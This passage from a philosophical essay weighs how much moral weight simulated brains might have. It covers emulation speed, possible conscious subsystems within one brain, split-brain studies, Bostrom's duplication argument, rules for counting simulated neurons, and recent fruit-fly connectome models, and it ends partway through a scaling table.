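Suppose a computer emulates a brain at 1/30 of normal speed and, for the sake of argument, that the emulation can feel. The emulation goes through the same sequence of states as the original brain, but each simulated second takes 30 seconds of clock time, so a pain that lasts 60 simulated seconds takes half an hour. In the table, one unit is one second of this pain at normal speed.

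| | Normal speed | 1/30 speed | 10 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 60 seconds | 1,800 seconds | 6 seconds |
| **If subjective duration counts** | | | |
| Pain per clock second | 1 | 1/30 | 10 |
| Pain per simulated second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total pain | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **If clock time counts** | | | |
| Pain per clock second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pain per simulated second | 1 | 30 | 0.1 |
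| Total pain | 60 | 1,800 | 6 |

If subjective duration counts, the computer's speed doesn't affect the total pain in an experiment of fixed simulated length. It does affect how much experience the computer produces in an hour, because the slow emulation gets through only two simulated minutes in that time. To get the total, we have to multiply the rate per clock second by clock time, or the rate per simulated second by simulated time. Multiplying the rate per clock second, 1/30, by 60 simulated seconds gives 2 units instead of 60.

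If clock time counts, moving the emulation to a faster computer would reduce its suffering without changing the sequence of its states, which is hard to believe. Suppose a programmer slows the emulation down by making the computer wait after each step. If the pain continues during these waits, it should also continue when someone saves the emulation to a disk and switches the computer off for the night. If the pain stops during the waits, the slowed emulation suffers no more than the original.

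A defender of clock time can answer that a slow processor is different because it is active throughout each step. But the emulation would go through the same states and give the same reports either way. The argument is therefore strong for anyone who thinks experience depends on the sequence of computational states, but weaker for anyone who thinks pain is a physical process in the hardware, which could last longer on a slower machine.

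The case for subjective duration is also clearer for emulations than for animals. We can match each state of the slow emulation with a state of the fast one, but we can't match a bee's states with a person's. We can therefore say that the two emulations have the same amount of experience without a theory of how long experience feels.

Measuring the emulation's CFF in simulated time wouldn't reveal its speed. A simulated lamp slows down or speeds up along with the simulated eye and brain watching it, so its light fuses at the same simulated frequency. A person's emulation would still have a CFF of 60 hertz at 1/30 speed or at ten times normal speed.

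If we instead connected the slow emulation to a camera pointed at a real lamp, and adjusted the light signal for the slower speed, the flashes would fuse at 2 hertz. This is 1/30 of the human value and matches the emulation's rate of experience per clock second. CFF works as a proxy here because the whole brain has slowed by the same factor. If a programmer changed only the simulated eye to respond as quickly as a bee's, its electroretinogram could reach 240 hertz while the rest of the brain ran no faster.

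## More than one conscious subject in a brain

So far, we have counted each animal or emulation as one subject, whatever the size of its brain. But according to the conscious subsystems hypothesis, some parts of a brain may have experiences that the person or animal as a whole is unaware of. When you burn your hand, you report one pain, but your brain might contain thousands of other pains that you don't report. If larger brains contain more of these subjects, they may have more moral weight even if their welfare ranges are no wider.

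### How many subjects could fit

Suppose a circuit the size of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,000 neurons, is enough for one subject. Without overlap, a human brain has room for about 620,000 such circuits, a chicken's for about 1,600 and a mouse's for 511. These numbers are proportional to neuron counts, so the hypothesis is another way to arrive at linear scaling. But we shouldn't multiply a person's whole welfare range by 620,000, because each circuit would presumably have only a fly's range. Someone who made both the range and the number of subjects proportional to neuron count would conclude that a person counts for about 1.5 million mice, instead of 1,211.

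Even a small probability that the hypothesis is true can greatly increase the expected number of subjects in a brain. At a probability of 1%, the expected number is 0.01 × 620,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 6,200, for a human and about six for a mouse. At one in a million, it is 1.6 for a human and barely more than one for a mouse.

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules make a similar calculation in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, written for Rethink Priorities. They consider circuits of 10,000 neurons because some adult insects have fewer than that. If the claim that circuits this small can be conscious and the argument's two premises each have a 20% chance of being true, the expected number of conscious subjects is 69,000 in a human brain and 177 in a chicken's. At 5% for each of the three claims, the human figure falls to about 1,076.

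These sums assume that subjects don't share neurons. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Luke Roelofs called this assumption unmotivated and argued that without it the number of subjects probably becomes indeterminate. For example, if a human brain would still be conscious with any two of its neurons removed, there are about 3.7 sextillion (3.7 × 10²¹) slightly different sets of neurons that might each be a subject. A one-in-a-billion chance that all of these sets are subjects would give each person an expected 3.7 trillion subjects.

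### Split-brain patients

The best-known evidence that one brain can contain two conscious subjects comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere processes the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left usually controls speech. In the classic experiments, patients said they had seen nothing when a picture appeared on the left, but they could pick out the pictured object with their left hand.

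*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on both sides of the debate, describes a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he couldn't say why. In another experiment, a digit appeared on his left and he guessed aloud what it was, while his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. It looks as if one person was giving another hints, but Joe may have known the digit and had trouble saying it.

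Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic account in *Split brain* (2017). The two patients they tested could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But both could report where a picture was and often what it was, wherever it appeared, and they did equally well whether they answered aloud or with either hand. This remained true when they were confident of their answers. Pinto's team concluded that the surgery had split the patients' perception without creating a second conscious perceiver.

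De Haan and colleagues list other possible explanations. The surgery leaves deeper connections between the hemispheres intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also have learned to signal to each other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. Two subjects who had cooperated this way for years might look like one.

More recent patients show the classic pattern. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* reports tests on a new group, one to six years after surgery. Patients with a completely severed corpus callosum did badly whenever one hemisphere received the information and the other had to respond. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), some of these patients also did a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, and they showed no sign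 of unified control. By contrast, Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that patients who kept as little as a centimetre of the corpus callosum behaved normally.

The new results make Pinto's findings look less typical, though not necessarily wrong, since his patients may have had more time to adapt. They still don't show how many conscious subjects there are, because unconscious processes can also run separately in each hemisphere. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking a patient to choose freely between four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, which a scanner could detect in each hemisphere. If the hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree only about a quarter of the time, and it would be hard to argue that there was only one mind.

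### Octopus arms and bird brains

Each arm of an octopus has roughly 44 million neurons, more than half as many as a mouse has in its brain. Because the arms work so independently, some people have wondered whether an octopus has nine minds, one for each arm and one for the central brain.

In *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds*, a companion essay from the same Rethink Priorities project, Gottlieb assumes that each animal is one subject unless there is good evidence otherwise. An octopus arm that searches a crevice by itself isn't good evidence, because unconscious processes can produce sophisticated behaviour. For the extra minds to matter to a hedonist, an arm would also have to feel something good or bad, and it might do so only in unusual situations, such as after a predator bites it off.

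Gottlieb puts the probability that a split-brain patient has more than one subject at no more than 10%, and the probability that an octopus has nine, including one for each arm, at no more than 2.5%. At these limits, the expected number of subjects is 1.1 for the patient (assuming that more than one means two) and 1.2 for the octopus. Even if each arm mattered as much as a whole octopus, the arms would raise the animal's expected weight by at most 20%, which is trivial compared with the range of Rethink Priorities' estimate for octopuses.

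Birds naturally lack a corpus callosum, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes the comparison between them and split-brain patients as overstated. If the comparison were right, it would at most double a chicken's moral weight.

### Circuits that would be conscious on their own

The main argument for the hypothesis doesn't require any surgery or unusual anatomy. It has two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
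2. A part that would be conscious alone is still conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.

The first premise is most convincing for a whole hemisphere. People can remain conscious after surgeons remove one hemisphere, so the other must be able to support consciousness without it. *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (Blackmon 2016) argues that if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, a typical human brain hosts many minds at once. If the left hemisphere is conscious after the right is removed, it is hard to see why the right's presence would have kept the left from being conscious before. But losing a hemisphere also changes the activity of the one that remains, so the surgery isn't a perfect test.

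The case for conscious subjects in smaller circuits depends on theories of consciousness. In global workspace theory, for example, consciousness depends on the brain broadcasting information widely, but a small group of circuits can also broadcast information among themselves. Unless reaching the whole brain is special, this local broadcasting might produce a small consciousness of its own.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block supports the second premise. In it, all the people in China use radios to pass signals to each other for an hour, in the pattern of a human brain's neurons. If mental states depend only on how a system's parts interact, the whole nation would have a mind for that hour. The people taking part would remain conscious, so a conscious being could be part of a larger one. Block thought it absurd that the nation would have a mind, and offered the case as an objection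 to this view of mental states.

Integrated information theory implies that the second premise is false. It doesn't allow subjects to overlap, so an intact brain has one main subject instead of many nested ones. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium, Christof Koch, a supporter of the theory, described what this implies for split-brain surgery. As the surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, the Φ of the whole cortex falls. At some point, cutting a few more fibres brings it below the Φ of one of the hemispheres, and one mind becomes two. The theory is therefore compatible with two subjects in a split brain without implying that an intact brain has two.

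But this makes the left hemisphere's consciousness depend on a few fibres that lead out of it, even if nothing inside it has changed yet. Anyone who finds that harder to believe than nested minds has a reason to keep the second premise.

### Why Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules remain sceptical

Fischer and colleagues think both premises deserve low probabilities, and they concentrate on the first. Researchers usually test theories of consciousness by comparing brain activity with what people report. Finding that a process accompanies reported experience doesn't show that the process is conscious wherever it occurs. Parts of a brain can't report anything, so this evidence doesn't extend to them.

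Flies can't report anything either, but we can watch a fly weigh a reward against a danger, while a fly-sized piece of your brain has no behaviour of its own to watch. The argument is therefore stronger against hidden subjects than against insects. It doesn't rule hidden subjects out, though, because it shows only that we lack evidence for them.

Fischer and colleagues also deny that complexity is enough. If a mental state depends on its role, a circuit can have that state only if it has the right links to senses, behaviour and other mental states. A fly's brain evolved to keep a whole animal alive, whereas 139,000 neurons in your visual cortex evolved to do a small part of a larger job. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were organised like a fly's brain. Some functions that may be necessary for feeling, such as selective attention, probably don't occur thousands of times in one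 brain. The extra neurons in a larger brain are more likely to provide finer perception or combine more information.

Even if hidden subjects exist, they may not share your feelings. A circuit that contributes to your pain might feel pleasure or nothing at all. If these circuits' feelings were unrelated to yours, relieving your pain would not help them on average, however many you had.

If circuits of the same size have equally strong feelings in every species, the hypothesis also implies that a person counts for about 390 chickens, because a person has about 390 times as many of these subjects. That is too few to change the result of even the most cautious cost-effectiveness estimate that Fischer cites, which favours chicken campaigns unless a person counts for more than about 5,000 chickens.

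The same low standard for consciousness would make small animals more likely to be sentient. Fischer and colleagues point out that the average person carries about two million mites, which might then deserve consideration too. They also cite an estimate of 20 quadrillion ants. If every human brain contained 620,000 subjects, humanity would have about 5 quadrillion, only a quarter as many as there are ants.

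They add that someone could invent equally speculative theories that favour small brains, for example that a small brain might have the most intense feelings because it has no way to soften them. Fischer and colleagues therefore recommend staying roughly neutral between types of brain, and at least limiting how much we spend because of this hypothesis. That is sensible when our probabilities could easily change, but the opposing theories would cancel out exactly only if they were equally likely and had equally large effects. Someone who really gives conscious subsystems a 1% chance, and always follows expected value, can't ignore them just because the idea is speculative.

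### Overlapping minds

Suppose two people share the sensations of one hand, and someone hits it with a hammer. Both are in agony, and most of us would think this about as bad as hitting the hands of two separate people. Now suppose that every person consists of many overlapping subjects, each lacking a different few of that person's cells. A large person then contains many more subjects than a small one, but hitting the large person's hand doesn't seem any worse.

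Roelofs and the philosopher Jeff Sebo try to explain both judgments. They argue that we should count experiences rather than subjects, so a pain that two subjects share counts once. But they suggest that how good or bad a sensation feels depends on the rest of a person's mind. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins with connected brains, seem to share the taste of ketchup, which Krista likes and Tatiana doesn't, so they may share the taste without sharing the pleasure or disgust.

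In the hammer example, suppose the shared sensation has a value of −2 and each person's own distress has a value of −8. The total is −18, close to the −20 for two people with separate hands. In a cloud of a million subjects who share everything, the total is −10, the same as for one person. Under Roelofs and Sebo's approach, a person's brain could therefore contain sextillions of nearly identical subjects without giving the person sextillions of times more weight.

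The approach depends on unpleasantness coming largely from the rest of the mind. If the brain instead produces it in one self-contained circuit, and the two people share that circuit, most of their agony would count only once. The approach gives us no reason to ignore 620,000 separate circuits with feelings that nobody else shares. Those feelings would still add up, so the probability that the circuits exist matters.

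### Two circuits in lockstep

Two subjects might also have exactly the same experience without sharing any parts. Suppose two computers run the same emulation and go through identical states. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether this produces two experiences (the view he calls Duplication) or one (Unification).

Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain. The universe may be infinite, in which case chance has probably produced every possible brain state somewhere already. Under Unification, nothing we did could then cause new pain. A defender of Unification can answer that a view may be true even if it has awful ethical consequences. Bostrom's other argument is harder to dismiss. If Unification were true, your brain could stop adding experience to the world whenever it entered a state that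 had already occurred in a distant galaxy.

If two identical computers have two experiences, then at some point one experience must become two. In Bostrom's split-wire case, this happens when an insulator is inserted between the halves of each wire, after which current can no longer get around a blockage in one half by flowing through the other. Moving the halves apart afterward doesn't change the number of experiences.

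Bostrom then imagines doubling a computer's components one at a time. If each pair combines its outputs before passing them on, there is still only one experience, because a single logic gate is far too simple to have an experience of its own. The doubled circuits could instead run separately for longer before they rejoin. Once a separate section of circuitry is large enough and runs long enough to produce experience by itself, that part of the experience occurs twice.

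The halves might also be only partly separate, with signals leaking between them at random. Bostrom argues that there can then be a fractional number of experiences, such as one and a half. A pain would feel no different, but there would be more of it, just as there is more pain when two people have identical headaches than when one does.

This matters for anyone who runs an emulation on redundant hardware. Suppose an engineer uses three processors to guard against faults, and the emulation has a pain that would amount to 60 units on one processor. If the processors compare results after every operation and all continue from the majority result, Bostrom's reasoning implies one experience and 60 units of pain. If they run independently and the engineer compares only their final results, it implies three experiences and 180 units, although the output is the same. If they compare results every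 simulated second, the number of experiences depends on how long a circuit must run alone to have one, which nobody knows.

According to Unification, the total is 60 units in every case. Someone who thinks Duplication and Unification are equally likely should expect 120 units from the independent processors. They could avoid the risk of extra suffering by making the processors combine their results after every operation.

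Bostrom's reasoning is also relevant to living brains. Chittka and Niven suggested that much of a large brain consists of the same circuits repeated many times. If these circuits are small and quickly combine their outputs, they are more like the doubled logic gates than like separate computers, and they would not add any conscious subjects.

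## What counts as a neuron in a simulation

A programmer can look up how many neurons a simulation has without examining brain tissue, but the answer depends on what the programmer calls a neuron. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a 2020 model of a small column of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 52,000 neurons simulated in detail and 179,000 much simpler ones around them to prevent distortions at the edge. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, counts 52,000 neurons in this model. A May 2026 article by the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, gives 230,000 for what is apparently the same model. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, the choice between these figures would change the column's weight more than fourfold.

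### From rate units to molecules

A rate unit, one of the simplest model neurons, outputs a single number that represents its firing rate. It multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds the results and passes the total through a curve that keeps it within limits. A rate unit can't distinguish ten pulses spread over a second from ten in a quick burst.

An integrate-and-fire neuron does produce separate pulses. It is a point-neuron model, so it has no shape, only a voltage that inputs push up or down and that leaks back towards a resting value. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this model for 127,400 neurons of a fruit fly's brain and took the connections from FlyWire's connectome. The voltage v, in millivolts, follows this equation:

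dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) ÷ T

Here g is the input still acting on the neuron, v_rest is −52 and T is 20 milliseconds. When a pulse arrives, each excitatory synapse adds 0.275 to g and each inhibitory synapse subtracts 0.275. The input then fades, losing about a fifth of its value in the first millisecond. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52.

Suppose a neuron is at rest when a pulse arrives through 100 excitatory synapses, raising g to 27.5. Over the next millisecond, the voltage rises by about 27.5 ÷ 20, or 1.4 millivolts, to −50.6. By then g has fallen to about 22, so in the next millisecond the voltage rises by only (22 − 1.4) ÷ 20, or 1.0 millivolts. If nothing else arrives, the voltage peaks about 4.3 millivolts above rest and the neuron doesn't fire. A single pulse would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make it fire.

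Every neuron in this model follows the same rule, whatever its real shape. The model also omits direct electrical connections between cells, long-range neuropeptides and neurons that signal without pulses. The last omission would be serious in a model of *C. elegans*, because many of the worm's neurons use graded changes in voltage instead of all-or-nothing pulses. A rate unit, though simpler, might represent them better. Shiu and colleagues add that the worm's wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads, which suggests that signals outside the synapses matter.

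The model's 127,400 neurons include one called Usnea, which helps start feeding in real flies. In the model, neither activating nor silencing it has the expected effect. When researchers disrupted neuropeptide processing in the real Usnea, the flies responded as if the neuron were silent, so its influence may depend on chemicals that the model omits.

A multi-compartment model represents a neuron's shape by dividing its branches into hundreds or thousands of short sections, called compartments, each with its own voltage and mix of ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross the cell's membrane. Two inputs can then have a different effect when they arrive side by side on one branch than when they arrive on separate branches. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) notes that merging compartments makes a model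 gradually less accurate, and that there is no established rule for how many are enough.

Even a model that divides each neuron into thousands of compartments may leave out glia, the brain's other cells, some of which influence signalling. It may also leave out neuromodulators, such as dopamine, which change how whole groups of neurons respond, and plasticity, the changes in synapses that allow an animal to learn. A molecular model could include all of these by tracking the substances inside and around each cell, down to individual molecules at the finest level, but it would need far more measurements than anyone has. Schons notes that a single detailed neuron model can already have 50,000 adjustable values, and that several incompatible sets of values may fit the same data.

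### How many units make one cortical neuron

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints a 2021 study in which Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a detailed model of one neuron. They gave a multi-compartment model of a large cell from a rat's cortex random inputs for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained networks to predict from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond, when the model cell would fire.

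For comparison, they did the same with an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) was enough. The first network that matched the cortical cell had seven layers of 128 units each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Of the sizes they tried, only networks with five to eight layers were accurate enough.

They then removed the cell's NMDA receptors, whose response to a signal depends on the local voltage, and therefore on what neighbouring synapses are doing. They increased the input to keep the cell firing as often as before. A single layer of 128 units was then enough, with only 43 milliseconds of input. Much of the cell's complexity therefore came from one type of receptor and its interaction with the cell's branches.

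Perhaps a biological neuron should count for many artificial ones. If we count every unit in the seven-layer network, a cortical neuron equals 7 × 128, or 896 units, while an integrate-and-fire neuron equals one. Using this conversion for all animals wouldn't change the ratios between them. But a simulation with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons would then count as having about 96 million biological neurons, somewhat more than a mouse has.

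Nobody has an agreed conversion rate, for several reasons. Beniaguev and his colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because better training or a different design might produce a smaller one. The size also depends on how much error they accepted. Other types of neuron would need different rates, and most neurons in the human brain are in the cerebellum, where the most common type has only a few short branches. The network also imitates a cell whose synapses never change, so 896 units may be more than are needed to reproduce a neuron's firing but too few to reproduce how it learns.

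Even an agreed rate for converting simulated units to neurons would measure how complicated a neuron's responses are, which may have little to do with how much it contributes to feeling. Removing the NMDA receptors reduces the network needed to model the cell from 896 units to 128, but we have no reason to think that an animal whose neurons lacked those receptors would have a seventh of the welfare range.

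### Three large simulations

The largest simulations differ both in what counts as a neuron and in how many neurons they have. The table's mouse figures come from the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025) and from GeekWire. The figures for the human-scale network come from Schons, who also says a modern laptop can run an insect-sized brain.

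| | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain (2024) | 127,400 | About 50 million, from a connectome | Integrate-and-fire | Fast enough for a laptop |
| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer (2025) | 9 to 10 million | 26 billion, mostly inferred | Hundreds of compartments each | Up to 32 seconds per simulated second |
| Human-scale network | 86 billion | Based on an MRI scan | Point neurons | About 120 seconds per simulated second, on 14,012 graphics processors |

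The mouse simulation has roughly two thirds as many neurons as a real mouse cortex but less than a quarter as many synapses. Its builders had to infer most of the connections, because the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to show them is about a cubic millimetre. *Fugaku Supercomputer Powers Detailed Mouse Brain Simulation* reports that the model leaves out plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input.

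The human-scale network matches the human neuron count, but its wiring between individual neurons isn't measured. The mathematician Jianfeng Feng and his team set the density of neurons and guided their connections using an MRI scan of his own brain, which can't show which neuron connects to which. When the team used the simulated activity to predict further scans of Feng's brain, the predictions correlated moderately with the real scans. This is a weak test because each point in such a scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more.

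If neuron count alone determined moral weight, Feng's network would have the same weight as Feng. Few people would accept this, even among those who think computers could be conscious. A defender can again reply that a proxy only has to work for typical brains. That is a good reason to use neuron counts to compare hens and pigs, but no reason to apply them to a simulation that doesn't copy the organisation of a real brain.

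The fly model allows a more controlled test. Shiu and colleagues stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether a motor neuron that lifts the mouthparts fired. It always fired with the real connection strengths, but when they shuffled the strengths at random among the connections, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. The shuffled networks had the same number of neurons and the same overall distribution of connection strengths as the original, so neither a neuron count nor a synapse count would distinguish them from it.

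Simulations can now also come closer to the brain's synapse count. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about two thirds of the estimate for the human cortex.

### Three ways to count

The easiest rule is to count the units simulated as neurons, but the result depends heavily on the modeller's choices. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes a fly model with 20,089 neurons. Shiu's model has 127,400, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single chip. By this rule, the newest simulated fly has about eight times the weight of the oldest, mainly because researchers have mapped more of the animal.

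Counting neurons also ignores how detailed each one is. *BrainFuse* (2026) reports replacing the integrate-and-fire neurons in a model of the cortex with neurons that have ion channels, which leaves the count the same. We could count compartments instead. The human-scale network has about 9,600 times as many neurons as the mouse simulation, but if each mouse neuron has 300 compartments, the human-scale network has only 32 times as many compartments.

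Another rule is to count the biological neurons whose function the simulation reproduces. The seven-layer network counts as one neuron, because it reproduces the function of one. Feng's network might count as almost zero neurons, because none of its units corresponds to a particular neuron in his brain. This rule fits the idea of an emulation best, but someone has to decide which functions matter and how accurately the model must reproduce them. Even the strongest sugar signal that Shiu and colleagues tried activated only 455 of the fly model's neurons, so a strict judge might count only a few hundred neurons rather than 127,400.

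We could also count the computation a simulation performs. Schons estimates that simulating a neuron and its synapses usually takes 1 to 10 million operations per second. At the upper figure, a network of 86 billion neurons needs 860 quadrillion operations for each simulated second. Fugaku can do about 400 quadrillion operations per second, so it could do nearly 13,000 quadrillion in the 32 seconds it took to simulate one second of mouse activity. By this rule, the mouse simulation could have up to 15 times the weight of the human-scale network. Programs rarely reach a computer's full speed, though, so the ratio could easily be below one.

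If we weighted simulations by how much computation they use, wasteful programs would get more weight. Linssen and Koene note that halving the length of each time step typically doubles the computation. Beniaguev's network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed neuron it imitated, so replacing every detailed neuron in a simulation with such a network might cut the simulation's weight 2,000-fold, although its neurons would fire almost exactly as before. We could count only the computation that is strictly necessary, but nobody knows how much that is. We would also have to count operations per simulated second, because the subjective rate already accounts for how fast the simulation runs.

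### Testing whether a copy is accurate

Counting reproduced neurons is the most defensible of these rules for an emulation, but it requires a way to test what the emulation reproduces. Linssen and Koene propose comparing the emulation's network activity and behaviour with those of the original brain. Network tests would compare how often neurons fire, how their activity correlates and how they respond to stimuli. Behavioural tests of a human emulation would include navigating a maze and recalling personal memories. The aim is to match the original rather than to score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

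Linssen and Koene acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a set of tests or on the scores an emulation would need. They consider even a comprehensive set necessary but not sufficient.

The fly model shows how hard it is to interpret an accuracy score. Of 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. But many of these predictions were about whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would move the mouthparts, and most types had no effect. The model was right about 101 of the 106 (95%), but always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92 (87%). Excluding these tests, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for such simple neurons. However, the predictions concerned feeding and grooming, so they don't show whether the model would weigh sugar against painful heat.

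### If the material matters

An emulation might pass every test and still feel nothing if consciousness depends on what a brain is made of. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a brain doesn't produce a mind. On this view, no level of detail would make a simulation feel pain, though a molecular model may predict a neuron's behaviour better than a rate unit does. Linssen and Koene set this debate aside and assume that emulation works.

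Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on the hardware's physical connections, so someone who accepts it would have to examine the chip as well as the program. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes running the fly's connectome on brain-inspired chips. The same simulated neurons might have a different moral weight on those chips than on a laptop.

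The best-known argument that feeling doesn't depend on what a brain is made of comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the neurons of a person with a toothache one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The rest of her brain keeps receiving the same signals, so she keeps saying that her tooth hurts. If feeling required living cells, her pain would fade or suddenly vanish while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe.

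Someone who agrees with Searle can answer that the person with the devices would say the same thing either way, because the devices preserve everything that leads to her speech. But this means accepting that a thinking person could be completely wrong about whether she is in agony. No test of firing or behaviour could settle the matter, because she would pass them all. As with integrated information theory, this doubt lowers an emulation's probability of sentience but doesn't change its neuron count.

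## Weighing emulations from worm to human

Nobody has emulated a whole animal, even one as small as a roundworm. Schons suggests that a faithful emulation needs at least a verified wiring diagram, neurons with realistic shapes, synapses that can grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, timing accurate to a millisecond and a virtual body. No existing model has all of these. The table includes his figures for the largest share of each animal's neurons that researchers have recorded individually.

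| | Wiring diagram | Neurons recorded | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete | About 50% | Whole nervous system in a virtual body, with few behaviours, often inaccurate |
| Fruit fly | Complete | About 1% | Whole brain, with simple neurons |
| Mouse | About a cubic millimetre | About 2% | Cortex, with mostly inferred wiring and no body |
| Human | Small pieces | About 0% | Point neurons, with wiring guided by a brain scan |

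Critics of the field point out that researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, attributes this more to a lack of good experimental data than to hardware or algorithms. It estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost a few hundred million dollars and might be possible within a decade. It also estimates that a serious attempt to emulate a mouse brain would cost at least a billion dollars, and a human brain at least ten billion. Money may not be enough to emulate a mouse, since Schons thinks good recordings of its whole brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever.

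### The embodied fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a real uploaded animal" and adding that nobody knows what its experience is.

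Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the virtual fly works. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns what the virtual body senses into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model that Shiu and colleagues built, then reads a handful of the model's output neurons. Some of these steer the fly, another sets its walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Controllers already trained to imitate a real fly's walking then move the legs.

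The company acknowledges that its program uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a real fly's brain, and that its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. It calls the activity in the visual system, which is prominent in the video, "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. Learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing.

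*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the simulated body produces most of the behavior in Eon's video. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn a command to walk into coordinated steps. The Eon model has none of these neurons. A programmer could replace the model's brain with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and the video would look much the same.

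Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team showed that we can learn little about a brain model from seeing its virtual body walk. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that they connected a simulation of the roundworm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told the magazine that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body the way Eon did. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that Eon's result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

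These objections don't affect the brain model's earlier successes, because Shiu and colleagues tested it without a body. But the video adds almost no evidence that the model is an emulation. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation research, proposes the stricter test that the model's neurons should fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. For example, a real fly has an internal compass that tracks which way it is facing, so an emulation should have one that works the same way.

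### The male connectome

Gaps in wiring maps are becoming less of an obstacle to emulating flies. In June 2026 a team led by laboratories at Harvard and Princeton published a map that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the map suggests that local circuits, near the body parts involved, control many behaviours. This makes the lack of a nerve cord in Eon's model more serious.

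A second map, of a male fly, followed in September. The research institute Janelia had already announced it in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, count 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. That is 20% more than in the female brain that FlyWire mapped, mainly because the male count includes the nerve cord. A linear rule would give a model of the male map 20% more weight than a model of the female one, although the extra neurons may have as little to do with feeling as those in a human spinal cord.

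Within weeks, hobbyists had built hundreds of demonstrations with fly connectomes. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, describes one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, one connected to Super Mario 64 and one that appears on a computer desktop. Webb thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but the games make him uneasy. He worries that people who get used to treating a copied fly brain as a toy may do the same with a copy of a cat's or a human baby's brain. That risk is a reason to form better habits, whether or not anything in the games can suffer.

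### From worm to fly to mouse to human

Suppose researchers eventually emulate a worm, a fly, a mouse, and a human. A fly has roughly 500 times as many neurons as a worm, a mouse 500 times as many as a fly, and a human 1,200 times as many as a mouse. The table shows the factor by which moral weight grows at each step, assuming the emulations differ only in their welfare range.

| Scaling | Worm to fly | Fly to mouse | Mouse to human | Worm to human |
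|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 500 | 500 | 1,200 | 300 million |
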